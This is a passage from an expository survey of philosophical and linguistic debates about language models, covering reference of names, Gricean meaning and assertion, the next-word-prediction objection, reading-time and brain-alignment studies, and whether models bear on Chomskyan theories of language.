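A harder problem is that the training text contains many separate practices of using the same name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this against a related theory from Cappelen and Dever, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but if the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of the information a model associates with that name, then a bank's chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The objection applies to any theory that ties a name to one source in all of a model's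 outputs. But the causal chain behind a name can also run through the current conversation. Koch notes that a model can pick up a name from a user's message, and the customer's message is a much better candidate for the source of "Muhammad" in the reply than training text about the boxer.

The remaining answers differ over how much of Kripke's account to keep. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp drops the requirement of an intention. She appeals to involuntary reference and to children to argue that mechanical repetition can pass a name on. Borg holds that inherited causal links, together with deference to the community, give a model's words their standard content, although the model still lacks what agency and conscious understanding require. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models join human causal chains, but thinks that the intentions of a model's designers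 can give its outputs meaning and truth-value.

Kripke held that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. If this intention only distinguishes continuing to use a name as others do from giving it a new referent, the case that a model's words refer is fairly strong, because a model trained to continue human usage does not need to choose between the two. The case is weaker if using a name at all requires the intention.

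### Inherited meaning and coined names

A photocopy means what the original means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a similar view of models, which they call "bibliotechnism". On this view, models are cultural technologies like libraries or printing presses, and their output is meaningful because they learned from meaningful text that people wrote.

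The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with a simple language model, an n-gram model, which chooses each word by how often it followed the last few words in a collection of text. Suppose the collection contains "Peano was born in 1858" and "Galileo was born in Italy". A model that looks back two words could write "Peano was born in Italy", because "Italy" has followed "born in" before. This sentence is new, but each part of it comes from a meaningful sentence in the collection. Lederman and Mahowald then extend the idea to modern models.

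Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is sensitive only to the form of its training text. If a community used exactly the same strings as English speakers but meant different things by them, a model trained on their text would end up with the same weights. That is true, but a photocopier would also make identical copies of both communities' books, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better point is that a copy preserves what an author intended, while no author intended the new sentence about Peano. The inheritance view therefore needs a further explanation of how new sentences get their meaning, even if it can already explain single words. Its defender can reply that the meanings of words and the rules of grammar determine what a new sentence means, as they do when a person reads one for the first time.

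Names that a model coins are harder to explain. If a model draws a cat out of typed characters and names its left ear "Zib", the name has no reference to inherit, because nobody in the training text used "Zib" for that ear. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism needs complicated additions to deal with such cases, and that even then it predicts behaviour less well than the simple hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They combine this with interpretationism, the theory that a system has such states if supposing that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. For anyone who gives that theory some credence, coined names are evidence that models have intentions. Someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness, or a particular inner mechanism, can accept that models behave this way and reject the conclusion.

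Other explanations require less. Pepp suggests a primitive capacity to have an object "in mind", which a model might manage by processing its own drawing. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description, such as "Zib, the left ear of the cat above", and that users could then adopt the name. The words in the description have inherited meanings, so it identifies the ear without the model having to point at anything. But the words must also count as naming the ear. If the model has no intention to name it, it is not clear that they do so before a user adopts the name.

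### Grice's conditions and assertion

To ask whether the model means anything by "Peano was born in Italy" is to ask about speaker meaning. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets it out in three conditions, all of them about what the speaker intends:

1. The hearer will form a certain belief or other response.
2. The hearer will recognise that the speaker intends this.
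3. This recognition will be part of the reason why the hearer responds in that way.

Someone who shouts "Fire!" to clear a theatre meets all three conditions, while someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic meets none, even though the audience may react the same way.

The first condition is the easiest for a model to approach. Developers have trained it to give informative answers, and it can change an explanation that the user has not understood. But a tendency to produce beliefs is not necessarily an intention to produce them, since advertisements also produce beliefs and have no intentions. A model would need something closer to a goal that guides what it writes, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on this is inconclusive.

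The second condition requires the model to intend to produce a state of mind in the user that is about the model itself. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Jacob Andreas's argument that models learn to represent communicative intentions because this helps them predict text. That would give models some of the abilities they need to meet the condition. But a model could represent Ana's intention to inform Ben without having such an intention itself, just as a novelist can write a liar's dialogue without lying.

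The third condition is that the model must also intend the user to believe the claim partly because he recognises that the model is trying to inform him. Grice's conditions concern the speaker's aims, so it is not enough that users react this way. A model with this aim would answer routine questions in the same way as one that had only learned to produce correct answers, so ordinary conversation provides little evidence that a model meets the condition.

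Leighton thinks Grice's conditions are too demanding as a test of taking part in language. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without such layered intentions. People who ask "How's it going?" don't usually intend to produce a belief, and "I hereby sentence you" has its effect because of the judge's office. These examples show that a speaker can use language without meeting Grice's conditions, though they do not refute his analysis of speaker meaning.

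A different tradition explains assertion by the commitments a speaker takes on. If Ana asserts that Peano was born in Italy, others may rely on her claim and ask how she knows, and she has to defend it or withdraw it. Robert Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which people track what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues on this basis that only the human in a chat keeps score. On his account, models produce sentences that people assess, but they undertake no commitments and bear no consequences when they are wrong. Fenoglio holds that no gain in capability would change this, because commitment is a position within a social practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

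A model can do part of what commitment involves. If it writes that Peano was born in Spain and the user objects, it can withdraw the claim and draw correct conclusions for the rest of the conversation. But the next user may get the same mistake, because the correction does not change the weights. The company that offers the chatbot can pay compensation or change the product, so any commitment belongs more naturally to the company. Leighton takes a position in between, arguing that models respond to the norms of conversation but do not own them, because they do not treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to.

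Many authors hold that chatbots make assertions. Almotahari (2025), who disagrees, lists Nickel, Kneer, and Freiman and Miller among them in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Freiman and Miller compare two identical airport announcements, one made by an employee and one by a computer. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way from both, so Freiman and Miller ask why the second isn't an assertion if the first is. One answer is that the airport makes the assertion in both cases and the computer merely transmits it. That answer is less convincing for a chatbot, which may write a sentence that nobody at the company running it has approved or even thought of.

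Koch mentions Mallory and Gubelmann among those who deny that models assert. Mallory regards treating model output as meaningful as a useful fiction, and Gubelmann argues that models cannot yet perform speech acts. Almotahari denies that models assert on moral grounds. He argues that successful assertion depends on cooperation, and that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", meaning that she gives her partner's goal in the conversation its proper weight and acts accordingly. On his view, whoever benefits from such respect owes it in return. We owe models no respect of this kind, so they cannot have it for us, and without it they cannot assert. Anyone uncertain about the moral status of models will hesitate to accept that we owe them no such respect. Almotahari also acknowledges that his use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology, and on a broader use the model's sentence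 about Peano could still count as an assertion. Green takes no position on whether models assert and claims only that they perform phatic acts.

### "It answered my question"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what users observe instead of testing models against a chosen theory of speech acts. When we ask ChatGPT a question, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that mental and linguistic abilities are connected, so having one requires having others. For example, to answer where Peano was born, a system has to understand the question, have some view about the answer, and be trying to do something by replying. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and intentions.

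The main objection is that "answer" is ambiguous. It may mean only that a suitable sentence appeared after the question, in the same loose way that people say a cash machine refused their card or a satnav thinks they are in a field. Everybody accepts that the model answered in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the model has beliefs. If "answered" means that the model understood the question and replied to it, then the model does have beliefs, but saying that it answered already assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

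Cappelen and Dever reply that users speak literally. One of their tests is whether speakers retract what they said. Someone who says that it is three o'clock will usually take it back if someone else points out that it is two minutes past, but someone who says that ChatGPT answered her question will not normally do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning requires such talk to be a pretence, and Cappelen and Dever reject that idea too.

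People may well be sincere and literal when they say that a model answers questions, but they can still be mistaken, as were the users who believed that ELIZA understood them. A model's answers are therefore a reason to take seriously the hypothesis that it understands, but the strength of that reason depends on whether other explanations of the answers fail. ELIZA's replies could be explained without understanding, because anyone who read its short list of rules could see how it turned a user's own words back into questions.

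## Does it matter that a language model only predicts the next word?

Many people think we can explain a language model's answers as easily as ELIZA's without assuming that it understands anything, because it only predicts the next word. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a version of this objection in 2022, which van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues discuss in *Large Language Models* (2023). If we give a model the words "The capital city of the Netherlands is", we are really asking which word is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. "Amsterdam" is the likely word, so the model produces it. On this view, we need not suppose that the model knows any geography or understood a question.

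### What good prediction can require

Language models are trained to predict text. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from this that predicting text is all they do. A training objective determines which results are rewarded, but not how the trained system achieves them. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, and this led to eyes because seeing helped animals reproduce. Similarly, training a network to predict text may lead it to work out the structure of sentences or to add numbers, if doing so improves its predictions.

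Suppose a model reads a new detective story with six suspects, and on the last page the detective announces, "The murderer is". The model can tell from grammar and common phrases that a name probably comes next, but not which one. If it divides its probability evenly among the suspects, it gives the right name a probability of about 17%, and the training penalty is 1.8. A model that has worked out from the clues that only the gardener could have entered the locked room might give his name 95%, for a penalty of 0.05. Training on such stories therefore rewards whatever leads to the right name, including reasoning about who was where.

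The example shows that good prediction can require working something out, but not that any model does so. A model might name the gardener because its training text included reviews of the novel, or because the culprit in such novels is rarely the obvious suspect. One name in a whole book also adds very little to the total penalty, so training may never get beyond these simpler methods. A researcher could test this by writing a new story, changing one clue so that it points to the cook, and checking whether the model then gives the cook a higher probability.

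After post-training, "predicts" no longer accurately describes what a language model does. In pretraining, a model's probabilities estimate how an existing text continues. When developers reward a model for solving a problem, there may be no existing text to predict, and the probabilities just determine what the model will write. The model still produces one token at a time, but that describes the form of its output, much as "she only presses one key at a time" describes how a novelist types. Van Dijk and colleagues leave post-training aside and argue that the objection fails even for a model that only predicts, because learning to predict also leads models to represent grammar and relations between concepts.

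### The parity reply

Another answer, the parity reply, accepts that models predict and adds that people do too. If human understanding also comes from a brain making statistical predictions, then an argument that prediction excludes understanding fails, because it would also show that people understand nothing.

It relies on predictive processing, or predictive coding, a family of theories holding that the brain learns by predicting what will happen and correcting itself when it is wrong (Antonello, 2026, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*). *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* describes how this would work for language. The brain processes speech at several levels, from sounds through words and phrases to meaning. Higher levels send predictions down, each level compares them with what arrives from below, and the difference, called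 the prediction error, leads to corrections. Someone who hears "She put the kettle on to make some" may expect tea, and so expect a "t" sound. If the next word is "soup", the error affects her idea of what is happening in the kitchen as well as her expectations about sounds.

Even if these theories are correct, language models resemble brains only loosely. A brain would predict sights, sounds and the results of its own movements, at many levels at once, while pretraining measures a model's error only on the next token. Most of the evidence for a closer resemblance comes from experiments that compare models with people's reading times or with recordings of their brain activity.

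### Reading times

Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one more. Apart from the choice of base, surprisal is the same quantity as the penalty in pretraining.

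*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 2.2 million measurements from six collections of English reading data and found that reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal. The effect of predictability therefore depends on ratios of probability rather than differences. As *Prediction in reading* illustrates, going from a probability of 0.05 to 0.1 should shorten reading time by as much as going from 0.5 to 1. Surprisal, which can be calculated directly from a language model's output, is thus a useful guide to how much effort a person needs to read a word, and this gives some support to the parity reply.

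One would then expect better predictors to match readers better, and in early studies they did. But Shain and colleagues got their best match from the smallest version of GPT-2, which did much better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many weights. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights. They used the reading times of 181 people for ten stories and of 10 people for 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the match became worse with each increase in size.

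The larger models differed from human readers mostly on names, nouns and adjectives, which they predicted much more easily than people did. Oh and Schuler think this is because the models have memorised so much text. A model trained on thousands of articles about a minor politician will predict his surname where an ordinary reader would not. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that for most models of current size the match with human reading times peaks after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny fraction of what developers now use.

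In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a different explanation. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so their eyes have to move on before the brain has fully combined the word with what came earlier. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple facts, such as how often one word follows another. Michaelov and Levy tested three families of models at many stages of training against eye-tracking data from 470 readers of short passages and 14 readers of a novel. The more closely a model's surprisal matched counts of two- and three-word sequences, the better it predicted reading times. Raw counts did nearly as well as the best models, so predicting reading times well is hardly evidence that a model understands what it reads.

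People also slow down in ways that surprisal does not explain. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" to be the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". To test whether surprisal explains the delay, researchers estimate from ordinary sentences how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then apply that rate to misleading sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) explains that the same rate should work for both if surprisal accounts for all of the difficulty. Oh and Schuler report that in earlier studies this method predicted much too short a delay. The models' probabilities may differ from people's, or readers may do something besides predicting, such as going back to reinterpret the sentence.

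### Brain recordings

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), the best-known brain study in this debate, has two parts. In the first, 50 people guessed each of the 5,113 words of a podcast from the words before it. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for someone who always guessed "the". Words that more people guessed correctly also tended to get a higher probability from GPT-2, with a strong correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

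Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains then listened to the podcast without trying to guess anything. Goldstein and colleagues used vectors representing the words to predict the signal at each electrode. Their predictions were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before a word began, and they concluded that the patients' brains were already predicting the word.

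Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, show why this doesn't follow. The word before "Holmes" is often "Sherlock", so a vector for "Holmes" carries information about how a brain responds to "Sherlock", even if that brain never predicts anything. They ran the same analysis on fixed word vectors and the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict words. Both gave the same apparent signs of prediction, and in the sound these signs remained after the corrections that researchers had proposed. The brain may still predict upcoming words, but these recordings are no longer direct evidence that it does.

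A second influential result has also been challenged. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings and reported that the models best at predicting words were also best at predicting brain activity. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found a flaw in the method. Schrimpf and colleagues had fitted their equations on some sentences and tested them on others from the same passages. Brain activity at nearby moments is similar for reasons unrelated to language, so a model can do well on this test just by treating neighbouring sentences alike. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that did only that, and it performed about as well as the largest GPT-2 or better. When they tested on whole held-back passages, the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity disappeared among models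 that take context into account. They limit this conclusion to the three sets of recordings and note that studies with longer stories often do find such a link.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, used separate stretches of the podcast for fitting and testing. Among models with between 82 million and 70 billion weights, larger ones matched the patients' brain activity better, though the improvement levelled off at around 7 billion and one model with 66 billion did worse. So over much of this range, larger models match brain recordings better but reading times worse. Reading studies use a model's final probabilities, while brain studies use its internal states, so a large model could represent a sentence somewhat as a brain does and still expect surnames that no reader would.

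Prediction may not be the reason that language models match the brain. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the layers that best predict the next word are not the ones that best match brain activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, by Antonello and Huth, offers another explanation. Learning to predict text may lead a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and a brain could use the same features without having learned them by prediction.

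The match also mostly concerns the brain's language network, the areas that specialise in language. Van Dijk and colleagues describe people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can still solve logic puzzles and reason about what others think. A resemblance to the language network is therefore better evidence about how models process sentences than about whether they understand the situations those sentences describe.

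### What the parity reply establishes

The reply works against the claim that nothing that predicts can understand, because people do both. It is less effective against the claim that a system that only predicts cannot understand. People would be a counterexample to that claim only if the brain did nothing but predict, and none of these experiments comes close to showing that. However, anyone who makes this claim has to explain what else understanding needs and why a system could not acquire it by learning to predict. The argument depends on that explanation, because saying that a system "only" predicts does not supply one.

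The reply also gives no positive reason to think that models understand. A phone keyboard that suggests words from a short table of counts also predicts, and nobody credits it with understanding. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) defend models against the charge that they only predict tokens, but say explicitly that their defence implies nothing positive about current systems. Masley (2026) does think that models understand, but in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* he first argues that most people have a mistaken picture of how their own minds work. He leaves the claim that models have what understanding requires for a second essay.

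### Differences between models and people

Critics of the parity reply can also accept that brains and models both predict, but argue that other differences, most obviously perception, matter more. Bisk and colleagues, whose argument van Dijk and colleagues discuss, point out that children can't learn a language just by listening to the radio. Perception connects words with particular things and supplies facts that writers rarely mention. But people blind from birth understand a great deal about the visible world, and many current models process images. A lack of perception gives us good reason to doubt that a text-only model understands what coffee smells like, but little reason to doubt that it understands what a prime number is.

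Action matters because watching is often not enough to tell whether one thing causes another or only accompanies it. Someone who only watches a barometer fall before storms cannot be sure whether pushing the needle down would bring rain, but could find out by pushing it. However, a language model can read about other people's experiments, and a model acting as an agent can change a program and see what happens. Being able to act also seems more important for acquiring causal knowledge than for keeping it, since a person who becomes paralysed still understands the weather.

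People usually read a railway timetable because they want to catch a train, but a language model has no such purpose. If understanding includes the ability to use information for a purpose, a system without goals lacks part of it. Yet someone can understand the rules of chess without wanting to play. Goals seem to matter less for whether a model understands what it reads than for whether it means anything by what it writes, since Grice's conditions for meaning something require them. Post-training also makes models pursue tasks, though this may not amount to having goals of their own.

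Large models learn from trillions of words, while a child might hear something like a hundred million. Needing more data doesn't mean a model understands less, just as a student who needs a thousand examples may end up understanding algebra as well as one who needed ten. The amount matters mainly because a model that has read so much is more likely to have already seen the answers to a test, so its results call for caution. Smaller models would allow a fairer comparison. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity almost as well as any. But Hadidi and colleagues include that study among those that tested on sentences from the passages they had used for fitting. Van Dijk and colleagues add that children have advantages too, since they also learn from seeing, touching and being corrected.

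Finally, people keep learning throughout their lives, while a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so what it learns from a user seldom outlasts the conversation. Some people with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and reason about it but remember nothing of it an hour later, and we don't conclude that they failed to understand it at the time. They did form lasting memories before they became ill, as a model did during training. Fixed weights therefore seriously limit how a model's understanding could grow, but they don't show that it has none.

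## Are language models theories of human language?

Researchers disagree about what language models can teach us about human language, and even a close match between a model and the brain's language areas would not settle the question. Some say that a trained model is itself a scientific theory of human language. Others treat it as a tool for testing theories, much as geneticists use fruit flies to study inheritance. Noam Chomsky, who founded generative linguistics, regards models as engineering products with no bearing on the subject. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) reports that Chomsky compared deep learning to a bulldozer, as something useful from which we learn nothing about human language.

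Generative linguists describe a speaker's knowledge of a language as a system of rules that can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Chomsky holds that children can acquire such a system only because they are born with a Universal Grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. On this view, a theory of language should explain why speakers accept some sentences and reject others, including sentences nobody has used before, and should rule out kinds of language that people could not learn.

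### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

Piantadosi argues that training a model is a way of choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to its square, and who writes one equation for both possibilities:

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

Doubling the distance halves the force if α is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 0. The physicist chooses a theory by finding the value of α that best fits her measurements. Piantadosi thinks a network's billions of weights similarly cover a vast range of possible grammars, and that training picks out one that predicts text well.

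He argues that this works without the innate principles that generative linguists considered necessary. The transformer has no built-in rules for questions or pronouns, yet models learn even hierarchical structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. On SyntaxGym, a standard set of grammatical tests, a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%, and advocates of generative grammar had apparently not entered a competing system. Ramchand (2025) describes the view of the linguist Chesi, who is more sympathetic to generative grammar but also wants it stated precisely enough to be tested in such comparisons.

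Chomsky's main objection is that language models are too flexible to explain anything. He wrote that nobody could present the theory "Anything goes" at a physics conference, because it would fit impossible laws of nature as well as the real ones. Piantadosi replies that a network trained on English no longer fits everything, since it gives most strings of English words a very low probability. Even an untrained network learns some patterns more easily than others.

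It is harder to show that a model explains what it predicts. The physicist can tell which answer is right from the value of α, but nobody can work out a grammar by looking at billions of weights. Piantadosi accepts that finding the theory inside a model takes further scientific work. He adds that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold either. But a person can use Newton's laws to understand why a planet moves as it does, whereas a linguist can see a model produce the right verb and still not know why it is right.

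*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) argues that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to explain why linguists' concepts remain necessary. Aliens who knew only atomic physics might predict that a clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, but they would miss the fact that someone wanted coffee. Similarly, a description of every weight that leads a model to write "are" would leave out the fact that the subject is plural.

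### "The keys to the cabinet are"

Researchers can't test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule just by checking that it gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The second sentence is grammatical but about 64 times less likely, because its words are rarer.

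Researchers therefore compare two continuations of the same text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A program that used only the last three words, "to the cabinet", would have no information about the subject, and one that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". If a model gives "are" a probability of 67% and "is" 9%, their surprisals are about 0.6 and 3.5 bits, so the model passes by 2.9 bits. Researchers then change "keys" to "key" and check that the preference reverses, in case the model gives "are" a higher probability whatever the subject.

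Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular subject. People get 85% right on this task. Fox and Katzir object that a person who makes such a mistake still knows the rule, while a network has only error-prone performance with no competence behind it. Futrell and Mahowald answer that researchers can distinguish the information in a network's internal states from how well later steps use it. They add that we also infer people's competence from their performance.

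A high score could still come from memory, since many sentences of this type appear in ordinary text. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues ruled this out by controlling the training text. They trained models on English-like sentences in which the verb always came right next to its subject. The text included "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". It was equally consistent with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that the verb agrees with the noun just before it. The models still preferred "is" in the new sentence, so they had generalised as English speakers do.

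The erasure experiment by Lasri and colleagues showed, from a model's internal representations, that the model uses information about grammatical number to choose its verb. It did not show which noun that information came from, because a program that matched the verb to the nearest noun would also use that noun's number. Ahuja's experiment provides evidence about which noun models use, though it tested different models. Together, the two experiments make it hard to maintain that networks learn only which words tend to be neighbours.

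### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

In 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Linguists disagree about which languages are impossible, but a common example is a language whose rules count words. Linguists who use this example hold that real grammatical rules refer to phrases. If a model learned such languages as easily as human ones, it could not explain why people don't speak them.

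In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by training small GPT-2 networks from scratch on altered versions of BabyLM, a collection of text with roughly as much language as a child encounters. One version shuffled the tokens of each sentence into a new random order. Another shuffled all sentences of the same length in the same way, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a counting version, a marker for singular or plural came four words after the verb, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The control version put the marker directly after the verb.

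They measured learning by perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. A perfect predictor of a fair die would have a perplexity of 6. Unaltered English had lower perplexity than any shuffled version throughout training, and random order had the highest. The reversed and counting languages had perplexities much closer to those of their controls. Networks learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, though less confidently than directly after it.

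Kallini and colleagues also examined how the networks solved the agreement task. They replaced part of a network's internal state for a singular subject with the state for a plural one and checked whether the network switched to the plural marker. In all three languages they tested this way, the information that controlled the marker started at the subject's position and later moved to the position just before the marker. The networks found the same kind of solution for the natural rule and the unnatural ones, but they found it sooner for the natural rule.

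Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the largest differences in difficulty are irrelevant, because random word order leaves no structure to learn and a separate scrambled order for each sentence length amounts to many languages rather than one. The networks learned several of the other languages almost as easily as English, so Bowers and Mitchell conclude that they lack human biases. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that every altered language in the study was harder than English. Both descriptions fit the results. The networks did not literally learn the languages with "equal facility", but a small difference in difficulty is far from an inability to learn.

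*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) mentions a further objection from the linguist Tim Hunter. He argues that the experiments never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. For instance, putting a marker directly after the verb doesn't require knowledge of phrases either.

Later studies have produced mixed results. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Ziv and colleagues added more natural languages and found that in most cases ease of learning did not separate real languages from impossible ones. Yang and colleagues could largely separate real and altered versions of the same language, but some real languages were harder to learn than altered versions of others. Xu and colleagues studied implausible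 rather than impossible word orders and found that models learned them more slowly but reached similar perplexities.

The amount of training text also matters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that when GPT-2 was trained on a small collection of text, its final prediction penalty was 1.96 times as high for a language with an odd-or-even rule for negation as for English. On the larger BabyLM collection, the ratio was 0.97, so the disadvantage had disappeared. Reversed text was still harder than English on BabyLM, with a ratio of 1.26.

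Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, found that much larger models handled most altered languages better. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each language than for the matching version of English:

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| New random order in each sentence | +84% | +92% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | +58% | +37% |
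| Marker four words after the verb | +33% | +13% |
| Whole sentence reversed | +1% | −0.5% |

Jia and colleagues believe that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form. But the Llama models had already trained on enormous amounts of normal text before this training, so they could treat reversed English as a code for a language they had already learned, which a child learning a first language can't do. Size alone also had less effect within the Qwen family. For the fixed scrambled orders, the gap was about 22% in models with half a billion weights and in those with 7 billion, and 17% in those with 14 billion.

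Networks seem to share people's bias towards languages in which useful clues are close together. McInnerney and colleagues isolated this bias with artificial languages of six symbols, in which the nearest symbols didn't help predict the next one. GPT-2 networks eventually came within 1% of the best possible score on all of these languages, but learned more slowly when the useful clues were further away.

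The evidence about people is weaker than the debate suggests. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2003 experiment in which German speakers learned invented counting rules as accurately as real Italian rules. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, stress that, in this research, brain activity differed between the two kinds of rule. Futrell and Mahowald think lack of practice might explain the difference. Adults who already speak a language may also differ from children, but it would be unethical to test this by raising a child on an impossible language.

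Even if models learned every impossible language easily, they could still show how a learner might acquire a real one. They would not explain why no community speaks a counting language, but the needs of communication or the limits of human memory might explain why some conceivable languages don't exist.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known argument for innate grammar starts from how little evidence children have. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple examples could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence. For "The man who is tall is happy", this would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, as Millière and Buckner set it out:

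1. The language children hear is compatible with many different grammars.
2. The correct grammar is not simpler or more natural than the others in any obvious way, so a general-purpose learner would have no reliable basis for choosing it.
3. Children nevertheless acquire it, without making the errors that other grammars would produce and without explicit correction.
4. So children have innate constraints, specific to language, that guide them to it.

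A model trained on trillions of words doesn't test this argument directly, because it has far more evidence than a child does. Suppose a revealing type of sentence occurs once in every ten million words. A child who hears a hundred million words will hear it ten times, while a model that reads ten trillion will read it a million times. Models also read edited text and computer code, while children hear speech. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) calls children's ability to become fluent from so little exposure the central mystery of language learning.

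Large models are evidence against the stronger claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from any amount of text. They also weaken one reason for expecting innate constraints to be strict. Modern networks can memorise their training data and still generalise well, whereas linguists and statisticians used to think that a learner able to consider too many hypotheses would memorise its examples and generalise badly. Futrell and Mahowald attribute the networks' ability to generalise to a soft bias, which makes simple solutions easier to reach without forbidding complex ones. Children might have innate biases of this kind, including some specific to language.

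Smaller training sets provide a fairer test. Piantadosi cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words reliably encode most syntactic and semantic features of language. Most further training seems to add other things, such as knowledge of the world. But a model can encode a feature without generalising correctly from limited evidence. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, the networks learned a rule based on word order instead of phrases. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the phrase-based rule. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech addressed to children and reported less encouraging results on questions.

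A network without built-in grammar can find the right rule from restricted evidence, but not reliably. Generative linguists have not built a model that matches children either. Futrell and Mahowald note that networks with built-in linguistic structure learn somewhat more efficiently but still need far more data than a child. Bolhuis and colleagues add that children pass through stages in which they use structures absent from adult speech, and they see nothing similar in how models learn. A convincing model of acquisition would have to match these stages as well as the final result.

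### From theories to tools

In 2025 and 2026, much of this dispute took place in commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article. Bolhuis and colleagues call models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still represent hierarchy. Children also hear a stream of sound without diagrams of its structure.

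In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) accepts language models as tools but not as models of cognition. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries it out. A pocket calculator and a child may both solve 17 + 5, but the child may count up from 17 while the calculator adds binary digits. Resnik considers the comparison between language models and people clearly wrong for the machinery, poorly supported for the procedure and problematic even for the problem. Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity in procedure, because a problem as hard as language may have few workable solutions. Their argument is a reason to look for shared procedures, but it is not evidence that they exist.

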